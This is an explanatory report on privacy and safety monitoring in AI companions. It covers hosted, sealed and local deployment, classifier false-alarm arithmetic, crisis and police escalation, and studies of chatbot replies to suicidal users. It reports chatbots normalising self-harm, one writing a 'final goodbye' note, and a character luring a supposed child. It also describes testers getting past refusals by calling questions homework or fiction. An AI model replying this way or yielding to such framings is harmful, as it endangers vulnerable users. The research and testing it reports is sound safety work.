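# On-device privacy and provider safety monitoring in AI companions

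## AI companions and where their conversations are processed

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products are made mainly for this purpose. Replika lets users choose a friend, girlfriend, boyfriend, wife or husband, and Character.AI offers characters written by its users, from celebrities to generic therapists. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma explain in *AICompanionBench* (2026) that, unlike chatbots for tasks, these products are designed for long-term, personal engagement, and that the companies want users to form an attachment. People also use general assistants as companions. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI.

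Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend on the question asked. Elon University put the figure at 27% of US adult internet users in May 2026, but it counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked more narrowly and found that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The Pew figures are closer to what most people would mean by "companion". Use is higher among younger people. One in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Nearly three in four American teenagers had tried an AI companion by the middle of 2025, and more than half counted as regular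 users, according to The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025).

In the Elon survey, 39% of these users had told an AI things they would not tell other people, and 31% considered their chatbot a friend, but only 31% had much trust that the conversations were private. One respondent described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Whether such a disclosure could lead to action depends largely on where the model runs and who can see what it receives.

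### One message in four arrangements

Some people tell a chatbot, and nobody else, that they no longer want to live. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend.

A hosted companion's model runs on the servers of a provider, the company that operates the service and can see or process the chats. The user's message leaves the phone and arrives at the server in readable form. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes ordinary chatbot messages as sitting in the cloud as plain text, open to inspection or storage.

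According to Replika's *Privacy Policy*, the company collects the messages a user sends and receives, keeps them in the account's history, and syncs that history across the user's devices. Automated systems, and human reviewers "where necessary", look for content that suggests a risk of serious harm, so that the app can show safety resources. Other companies supply some of the AI models and receive part of the conversation after Replika has taken steps to de-identify it. Replika also holds an email address and a rough location, which it could use if it decided to do more than display a helpline number. Passing a flagged chat to a human reviewer, a chosen contact, a parent, a crisis service or the police is called escalation.

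A provider that can read conversations and act on them may still do so badly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reads disturbing ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with them. Hosting a companion on a provider's servers doesn't guarantee good replies either. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a language model play nine users with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and sent their messages to Replika in 25 high-risk scenarios. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, often because the companion mirrored or normalised what the user had disclosed. The researchers chose scenarios likely to provoke harmful replies, so the figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in everyday chats,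 but they did test messages like the one in the example.

A provider can respond to a bad reply by changing the system for all users. OpenAI reported that giving ChatGPT more safety-related context, which did not require users to install anything, improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

**A hosted companion can run in sealed hardware.** The model still runs in a data centre, but inside a protected zone of the server, designed so that its operator cannot look inside. The best-documented case is Meta's Incognito Chat, announced in May 2026 for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promises that not even it can read the conversations and that it does not save them. Another project, Confer, comes from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messenger Signal. According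 to Freedom of the Press Foundation, it encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device generates and stores.

In Incognito Chat, the user's message becomes readable only inside the sealed zone, where the model writes its answer. Good Morning America quoted Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, as saying that on harmful topics the chatbot steers the user towards helpful information if it can, then refuses, and may eventually stop responding. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain that safety classifiers, programs that score a message for some danger, run inside the zone next to the model. The classifiers can trigger a refusal, but unless the user reports the exchange, Meta's staff see neither the message nor the refusal, so they have nothing to refer to anyone.

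Meta can still change the model and the classifiers centrally, but it has to publish a record of the code it runs, because the user's device checks the server against that record before sending anything. Meta can no longer go back through conversations in which the chatbot failed, such as by answering a suicidal user badly. In eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks that questions to an AI should remain private, but notes that users then place "a great deal of trust" in the AI not to lead them astray.

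Incognito Chat is also a rather poor companion because it keeps no memory between sessions. Christakis and Swire suggest that the user's device might store the memory instead. The feature's availability was still uncertain in August 2026, when, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, Meta's launch page still described it as rolling out over the coming months.

A local companion runs its model on the user's own phone or computer. In the simplest version, a company publishes an app that includes the model. A message about not wanting to live then stays on the device unless the publisher has built the app to send something out. If the app keeps a history, it is stored as a file on the device. A partner or parent who can unlock the phone may be able to read it, and an automatic cloud backup could copy it elsewhere.

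Nobody at the publisher learns of the message, so nobody there can respond to it. The app can still respond if its makers planned for such a message. It might display a crisis line or offer to call someone the user named earlier. The publisher can later improve that response for people who install a new version.

Running an AI companion on the phone lowers the quality of its responses. ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* quotes Cathcart telling WIRED that, for privacy, people would want to run everything on their own phones, but that the benefit of these models comes from using more and more computing power.

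A user can assemble a companion from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The user adds a program to run the model and a chat window, and writes a description of the character it should play. Messages stay on the user's machine. Whether a copy survives depends on settings the user chose, perhaps without much thought.

When a companion runs entirely on the user's computer, only the software could act on a suicidal message, and only as far as the parts the user chose allow. The model's developer may have trained it to respond with concern and a helpline number, and the downloaded copy includes that training. But the training may be gone if the user picked a version that somebody has modified to refuse nothing. The developer can release a better model later but cannot replace the copy on the user's computer.

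A user could add a second model to detect danger, but a small one may be unreliable. Ren and colleagues tested 20 models on sorting 2,123 real Replika conversations into eight kinds of harm or none. The small open-weight model Llama-3-8B was right 26% of the time, while GPT-4o, a hosted model, was right 86% of the time. This gap probably overstates the weakness of small models. The researchers selected the conversations using Llama-3-8B and five other open-weight models, favouring those on which the six disagreed, so the test included many cases that are hard for models of this kind. Sorting conversations into nine categories is also harder than recognising that somebody has said they want to die.

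### What a device takes away and what it gives

These arrangements differ in whether anyone outside the conversation can read it and whether anyone other than the user can change the companion. Three safety functions depend on these differences.

Misuse detection means noticing that a user is using the companion for harmful purposes, for example to plan violence against someone else. Crisis escalation means bringing another person into a conversation like the one in the example. Policy updates change what a companion already in use will say or do, usually because something went wrong.

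| | Hosted | Hosted in sealed hardware | Local app with a publisher | Assembled by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse detection | Software and staff can review chats | Software can refuse or block; staff see only what users report | Only the checks that ship with the app | Only the checks the user adds |
| Crisis escalation | The provider can involve another person | The chatbot can point to help; staff cannot step in unless the user reports the chat | The app can point to help or offer to call someone | The model may point to help, depending on its training |
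| Policy updates | The provider changes the service for everyone | The provider changes the service, without seeing most failures | The publisher offers a new version; the user installs it | The user decides |

Misuse detection protects third parties who never agreed to anything, and some of it can continue when the provider no longer reads conversations. In Meta's Incognito Chat, repeated attempts to get around the safety layer lead to a temporary block, which the software can impose without Meta seeing what the user wrote. Users who assemble their own companion would have to install the check against their own misuse.

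A companion that runs on the user's own computer offers confidentiality, control and continuity. For *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) talked to five popular therapist characters on Character.AI, and all five claimed that the conversations were confidential. "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," one wrote. But the company collects chat communications and may share user data with third parties. The same promise would be close to true from a companion on the user's own computer, if the computer were reasonably secure.

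Control means that the user decides what the companion is like, what it remembers and when its memory is deleted. Many people already want some of this control. In the Elon survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions for how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality. On a hosted service, they do so within limits that the provider sets and can change.

Continuity means knowing that the companion will still be available and recognisably the same next month. A provider can retire a model or close. In Elon's survey, 24% of respondents said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot if they no longer could, and another 40% said they would miss it a bit. A user who has the model's files can keep running them whatever happens to the company that made them. But a model that answers a desperate message badly will also keep doing so, because its files stay the same.

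### Local apps and companions with no company behind them

For safety purposes, on-device AI falls into at least two categories, though discussions often treat it as one. The publisher of a finished app can prepare for users' messages even though it will never see them. It chooses the model and can test it on conversations about suicide before release. It can also add a safety classifier, write the crisis notice, check the user's age and correct all of this later.

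Replika is a hosted service, but it already runs one safeguard, its age check, on the user's phone where the phone allows it. The check analyses a selfie that never leaves the phone, and the company receives only an age band and the time of the check. A local companion app could do the same and keep even the age band on the phone. Its publisher, however, could not easily find out whether a crisis notice ever appeared or whether it helped.

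A companion that a user assembles from separate parts has no publisher. One group trained the model, another may have modified it, and others wrote the chat window and the program that runs the model. Any of them might build a safeguard into their own part, but none of them knows that the companion exists, so the user is responsible for any safeguard it needs as a whole. A careful adult may accept that responsibility or even want it. A person in crisis, or a fourteen-year-old following a guide, would be relying on whatever they had happened to set up beforehand.

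Some software falls in between. A company publishes the chat window and lets the user load any open-weight model into it. The company can still add a crisis notice to the window, but it does not control the replies, which may come from a model it has never tested.

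## How providers detect danger in chats and escalate it

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Staff could read only a tiny fraction of what they write, so the provider has to rely on software to flag chats that may be dangerous, and people review only some of those. The response can range from a helpline number under the chatbot's reply to a report to the police. OpenAI has described its procedure in some detail, and outside groups have tested parts of it.

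### What the software looks for

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several kinds of automated detection. The simplest are blocklists, which check what a user sends for forbidden terms, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Classifiers give each chat a score, and the company has to choose the score at which a chat is flagged. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can assess a longer passage.

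Lists work poorly for most of what people say to a companion, since a novelist and someone planning a shooting might write the same sentence about it. OpenAI also looks for patterns that build up over a long conversation or across several, because a message may seem harmless by itself. For example, asking how to find a new home for a dog becomes worrying if the same person wrote last week that they did not expect to be alive by summer. A provider can connect the two messages only if it has stored something from the first. Meta's Incognito Chat could not connect them because it has no memory between sessions.

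### Why most flags can be false alarms

Few users are in danger in any given week, so even a good classifier can flag more people who are safe than people who are not. The share of flags that are correct depends on three quantities. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of users who are in the danger that the classifier looks for. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those users whom it flags. Specificity, *c*, is the share of everybody else whom it leaves alone. Then:

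share of flags that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction is the correct flags. The bottom is all flags, correct ones and false alarms together.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 who show these signs. It would also flag 9,985 of the other users, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

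Better sensitivity hardly helps. A classifier that caught all 1,500 would still be right only 13% of the time. Specificity matters far more:

| Specificity | Correct flags per million users | False alarms per million users | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

The table optimistically holds sensitivity at 90%. The easy way to reduce false alarms from an existing classifier is to raise the score required for a flag, but the classifier then misses more people. If a stricter threshold raised specificity to 99.9% but cut sensitivity to 60%, nearly half the flags would be correct, but the classifier would miss 600 of the 1,500 users instead of 150.

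The 1% false-alarm rate in the example is per user, but a classifier may score each conversation separately. At a 1% rate per conversation, a user who has ten conversations in a week would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰), if the errors are independent. Heavy users of a companion would trigger false alarms most often because they talk to it more.

At a billion weekly users, the first row of the table would mean about 11 million flags a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, OpenAI would need nearly 24,000 people working full time. The group that the Pulitzer Center described was tiny, so OpenAI must be sending its reviewers far fewer cases, whether through better classifiers, stricter thresholds or further automated checks.

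Human review can remove many of the remaining false alarms, but each further check also misses some people who need intervention. Suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of the genuine cases in the first row and correctly dismiss 95% of the false ones. They would escalate 1,215 genuine cases and about 500 false ones, so 71% of the people they acted on would be showing the signs. The classifier and reviewers together would have missed 285 of the original 1,500 genuine cases.

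The ratio of false alarms to correct detections is worse for planned violence, which is much rarer. If one user in a million were planning an attack, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity would raise about 110 false alarms for every such user it caught.

A correct flag in these calculations also doesn't always mean that a life is in danger. OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers people who write explicit signs into their chats, and some of them will never act. It leaves out people in serious danger who write nothing explicit.

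### The first response is a different reply

A false alarm does little harm if the only consequence is a gentler answer and a helpline number, so a provider can respond this way on weak evidence. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for suicide or violence, to try to calm the situation, and to show crisis services for the user's area. OpenAI has announced that from the end of October 2026, ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

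Replika's privacy policy gives this step, showing the user safety resources, as the purpose of its checks.

Chatbots don't always change their replies when they should. Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, the chatbot failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were warranted.

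A helpline number can also appear beside a harmful answer. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds and published the results as *Safety Not Found*. The blogger Markus Brinsa gives the fullest account of the method in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers asked each account the same 30 questions, ten each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, and started a new conversation for each question. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then pressed each of the 71 safe answers for up to 20 more minutes, often by describing the question as homework or fiction. This raised the harmful total to 98 of 120 (82%).

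The group counted an answer as harmful if it contained enabling information, even when a warning or a crisis panel came with it. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" note to a child's parents within 57 seconds once the researchers called it a fiction exercise. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings and objected that testers do not apply the method consistently across AI products. The 82% measures how well the safeguards withstand repeated attempts, which a determined teenager may well make, but neither percentage measures how often an ordinary teenager gets such an answer.

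Filters on single messages can also fail, because filtering one message doesn't end the conversation. Brinsa reports that Character.AI filtered one message during a sexual exchange between a character and a researcher posing as a 12-year-old, but the character then tried to move the supposed child to a private chat.

### Human reviewers and account bans

When OpenAI's software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer may examine it along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI restricts what reviewers can see and requires them to keep it confidential. The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation, or decide that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence.

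OpenAI says it aims to close an account immediately if the offence warrants a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal. In most of these cases, OpenAI doesn't notify anyone other than the user.

Banning a user from a companion app stops them from getting its help with a violent plan, but it also takes away something they may rely on, and the company can no longer watch the account for signs that things are getting worse. A banned user can try to open another account or install a local model that no company monitors.

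### Trusted Contact

Adults who use ChatGPT can arrange in advance for someone else to be notified of a crisis. OpenAI began releasing this feature on 7 May 2026 and explained how it works in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

In the settings, the user names one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature becomes active only if they accept. If they decline, the user can ask someone else. Either the user or the chosen person can end the arrangement later.

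If OpenAI's software then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small, specially trained team reviews the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on having that conversation. It doesn't include a transcript or details of the chat.

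The design limits what the contact learns. A sister who gets the message knows that she should call her brother, but not what he wrote. As a result, she also can't tell how urgent the matter is or whether the reviewers misread it. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

The warning comes before the human review, so users whom the software has flagged wrongly also see it, even if the reviewers dismiss the case and nobody contacts anyone. For a user who is in danger, the warning may prompt a call to a friend. The user also knows, perhaps for an hour, that someone may be about to find out. The feature's design does not establish whether such notices help people in a crisis.

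Because the feature is optional, it would produce fewer flags, and a larger share of them may be correct. If 1% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users enrolled, the earlier assumptions would produce about 113,000 flags a week instead of 11 million. People may also enrol because they know they are at risk. If 1.5% of those enrolled showed signs of suicidal planning, ten times OpenAI's overall estimate, 58% of the flags would be correct instead of 12%.

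But the feature can't help people who don't enrol. Someone who hides a crisis as carefully as Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might not want to name a contact during it, though they might have named one earlier, when they felt better.

### Alerts to parents

For teenagers, a parent receives the notice. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can link their own account to the teenager's, but cannot read the conversations. If the software and the reviewers detect signs of acute distress, the parent gets a warning with only the information OpenAI thinks is necessary to keep the teenager safe. In 2026 OpenAI said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. Constantin reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also notified parents if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

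Parents who have not linked an account with their teenager's get no notifications, though the teenager still gets the teenage version of ChatGPT, according to the methodology in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Teenagers who register as adults may not get that version. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, but the testers' adult-registered accounts never switched to the teenage version in many days of testing, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

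Two groups tested the alerts on linked accounts in the autumn of 2026, and both found them unreliable. The Center for Countering Digital Harm linked each of four teenage accounts to a parent account in the same country and waited at least a day before asking anything. According to Brinsa, the British and Irish parents each received a warning within 15 minutes of the testers first raising suicide or self-harm. The parents in the United States and Canada received nothing in at least five days of checking. The Irish parent later received a second warning that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. No parent was alerted to the questions on eating disorders or drugs.

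The group concluded that ChatGPT had failed to notify parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). How serious that is depends on how many of the questions warranted an alert. The system looks for signs that a teenager may come to harm, not for bad answers from the chatbot, and a reviewer could reasonably decide that a question about drugs does not warrant telling the parents. The difference between countries is harder to excuse, because all four accounts sent the same 30 questions but only two of the four parents were notified. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the software missed the American and Canadian chats or a reviewer read them and decided against a warning.

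Common Sense Media's testers got worse results, with two parent alerts from 450 prompts to ChatGPT, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, a lower bar than a parent alert. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, the testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering anything.

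OpenAI disputes these findings. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Linking two accounts can take several hours because OpenAI checks that the adult really is the parent. For linked accounts, the company says it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour. Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI, replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That is a weak reply if linking can take several hours, but the delay can't explain the lack of alerts in the other group's test, where the researchers had waited at least a day.

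The two tests gave conflicting evidence about what triggers an alert. Common Sense Media received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that an account's history matters more than the severity of what a teenager writes. The British and Irish accounts in the other test had no such history, but their parents received alerts within 15 minutes, so history may well raise the chance of an alert but isn't required.

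These small tests show that the system can miss a child's messages, so parents who receive no alert can't assume their child is fine. The tests don't measure how often alerts fail for real families.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. About a dozen employees reviewed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), and some recommended reporting the user to the police. OpenAI's leadership overruled them because the conversations did not meet the company's "higher threshold" for a referral. OpenAI banned the account and told no one outside the company.

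In February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself, according to the Canadian police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured, and The Next Web reports 27.

After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had not caught her. OpenAI then reported the second account to the police.

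OpenAI gave its explanation in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that in June 2025 the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since changed its criteria with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and no longer expected a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it considered a referral. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would report the account if it discovered it now.

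O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. The letter does not mention any search of accounts it had already banned under the old criteria. Such a search might have found this account in time to report it.

In the letter, OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular checks on the thresholds at which its software flags violence. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for the company's failure to alert the police.

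In this case, the software and the first stage of human review both worked. The company failed at the last decision, when it followed its rules and did not call the police, although some of its staff wanted to. A referral would have given the police about eight months' warning, though nobody can know whether they could have prevented the attack. With a local companion, nothing would have been flagged, and the company would not have had to decide whether to call the police.

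### Referrals to the police since then

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to a company post on 30 October (Rijo, 2026). With a billion weekly users, that is roughly one referral for every five million people, so the threshold for a referral remains high.

Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter, so nobody can tell how much difference the new criteria made. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest. Without outcomes, nobody can tell how many of the 200 referrals were false alarms. The figure also can't measure how many dangerous users OpenAI missed.

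OpenAI says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and cites two news reports. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and left in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man wrote and not what ChatGPT replied. If the lawyer is right, the police lacked ChatGPT's half of the conversation, which might show whether it had encouraged him or whether the exchange was fiction.

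The public information doesn't show whether OpenAI prevented a murder or whether a man who wouldn't have killed anyone lost nearly two months of freedom over things he typed to a chatbot. By the arithmetic above, a company that accepts less specific evidence of a rare danger will report more people who are dangerous and more who are not.

Two other figures are easy to confuse with these referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but governments initiated those. It also lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation. Those reports far outnumber the 200 referrals, partly because the task can be simpler. Hash-matching can recognise a known illegal image without anyone judging what the user intends to do.

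OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

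## Whether monitoring and outside intervention help users in crisis

Without outcome data, OpenAI's police referrals can't show whether escalation works. A user who switches to a local companion loses whatever protection the provider's monitoring offered. Researchers have tested in some detail how chatbots reply to suicidal messages, but much less is known about what happens once another person is told. The evidence on that comes mostly from schools, crisis lines and hospitals, where people have been intervening for longer.

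### How chatbots reply to a suicidal user

In October 2026, Liao, Lim and colleagues published *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The team was based mainly at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They used the same simulated users to test the public versions of four companions and four general assistants. The companions were Replika and three Character.AI characters called Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader. The assistants were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

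A language model played six suicidal people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The researchers based the profiles on known warning signs and a Singaporean study of suicides, and had the characters write as people in Singapore do, including in Singlish. Each character had one version at the "ideation" stage, who thought about dying but had no specific plan, and another at the "planning" stage, who described a plan with a method, means or timing. The test ran ten conversations for every combination of chatbot, character and stage, for a total of 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

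Another model, GPT-5.4, then labelled every turn. It rated the danger in the user's message, judged whether the chatbot had recognised it, and checked the reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. Harmful behaviours included agreeing with the user's hopeless beliefs, taking the place of human contact and helping to advance a plan. A reply could receive several labels, and a harmful sentence was still labelled as harmful when another sentence was sympathetic.

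At the suicidal ideation stage, the companions referred the user to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. When the user was planning suicide, the companions did so in 17.9% of conversations and the general assistants in 96.7%. A single referral anywhere in the conversation was enough to count.

The test also showed that a chatbot can recognise a crisis and still reply harmfully. The researchers counted a conversation as fully recognised if the chatbot's response matched the danger in at least 60% of the turns that contained danger, and if the chatbot missed no message about a plan.

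| Chatbot | Conversations with full recognition | Conversations with five or more harmful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| The four companions | 44–58% | 77–93% |

Grok recognised the danger nearly as often as Claude but was far more harmful. When the simulated widow said she wished God would take her, Grok thanked her for her trust, declined to suggest a doctor and offered to talk at three in the morning. It then called her thoughts about dying "honest, not bad". Replika did worse at the planning stage. When the widow said she was about to act on her plan, it replied "Rest when you're ready", as if she were going to bed. Among the general assistants, the correlation between recognising a crisis and avoiding harmful replies was weak (−0.165), although the paper's conclusion describes the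 two as moving together.

These products all run on servers, where their providers could have read every message, but that access did not make the companions refer users to help. The gap between 5.4% and 82.9% must come from the models and from how the companies set up their products, and the data can't separate the two. A lack of monitoring alone therefore doesn't make a local companion's replies worse, though a model small enough to run on a phone may be less able to produce good ones.

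The test could not show whether staff escalated any conversations, because the researchers saw only the chat and not whether the company had flagged it internally. They did observe one safeguard, a Character.AI filter that interrupted a conversation in which the simulated 42-year-old man had been describing his plans, but only at the eighteenth turn. The conversation then resumed, and the character never mentioned a crisis service.

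Six experts reviewed the label definitions but not how GPT-5.4 applied them. GPT-5.4 may also favour products from its own maker, OpenAI. That can't explain the main result, since Claude, from a rival company, had the fewest conversations with repeated harm. A more serious problem is that simulated users may not write or react as real ones do. The figures also describe the products as of mid-2026, and companies change these apps without announcing it.

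Juneja and Lomidze found a much lower rate of harm in Replika, 15.2%, partly because they counted single replies instead of whole conversations. They also included situations that were not crises, such as infidelity and money. In their most dangerous scenario, in which users with eating disorders talked about compensating for what they had eaten, 62.5% of Replika's replies were harmful.

### What a test of escalation would need

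To find out whether outside intervention helps, a researcher would have to compare users who were contacted with similar users who were not. Comparing the same users before and after contact would be misleading, because people often write to a chatbot at their worst moment and many would feel better a week later anyway.

A provider could test whether intervention helps, without deliberately withholding help from anyone, by comparing users who score just below the threshold for a flag with those who score just above it. The two groups should be very similar, so a difference in what later happens to them would probably be due to the intervention. The provider would need to know what happened to both groups, but chat logs don't record deaths or hospital admissions. There appears to be no published study of this kind for AI companions.

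Facebook has used software to detect suicidal posts for years, so it is an obvious place to look for a precedent. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a 2022 review, sorts the research into four groups: suicide announcements, live-streamed suicides, grieving by relatives and friends, and prevention. Research in the first three groups covers what people do on the site, so it can help a company decide what to look for, but it can't show whether a flagged user is safer after someone responds. Unlike with an AI companion, a Facebook user's friends may also see the post and react before the company does.

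### Monitoring in schools

American schools have widely used software to watch for suicidal students. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. Its procedure resembles OpenAI's. Software scans what students write on school devices and accounts, and sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers if it finds signs of self-harm or violence. If the reviewers think it may be serious, they alert the school, by telephone if the danger seems imminent. If no one answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

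School monitoring software has an advantage over a companion's provider, because its alerts go to an adult who can speak to the student the same day. But Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably lowers suicide rates or violence. They quote a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, which found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025), which reviewed the websites of 14 monitoring companies, also noted the lack of research. Only six of the 14 companies reported that people review the alerts. O'Daffer and colleagues listed Gaggle among those without reviewers, whereas Bryan and Lurye described the work of Gaggle's reviewers, so it is hard for outsiders to establish whether a company has people reviewing its alerts.

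Two other studies are relevant but don't show whether intervention helps. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* uses data from Bark, a monitoring service that covers more than five million children. It examines which online risks come before suicidal behaviour, which could improve detection, but it doesn't test whether alerts help. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* studies a chatbot, which is closer to an AI companion. When the software detects a risk, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a severe problem, they get a helpline number and help with a safety plan, and the school gets an alert. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. But the study compares students before and after using the program, so it can't separate the effect of the alerts from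 that of the chatbot or the passage of time.

Schools do have counts of alerts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports the Associated Press's analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle's software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Officials did not dismiss the other 400 or more alerts, and they say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. These figures don't show how many of those students a teacher or friend would have noticed anyway.

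In Vancouver, Washington, the monitoring software Gaggle issued alerts about roughly 10% of students within a year. A counsellor there said that families often did not know their child was struggling, and that an alert made it possible to get help. This may be the strongest argument for monitoring, and it applies equally to someone who confides only in a chatbot. But alerts about at least six students in the district may have revealed to school staff that the students were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender. Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after complaints about similar disclosures, although most staff in its pilot had found the software helpful.

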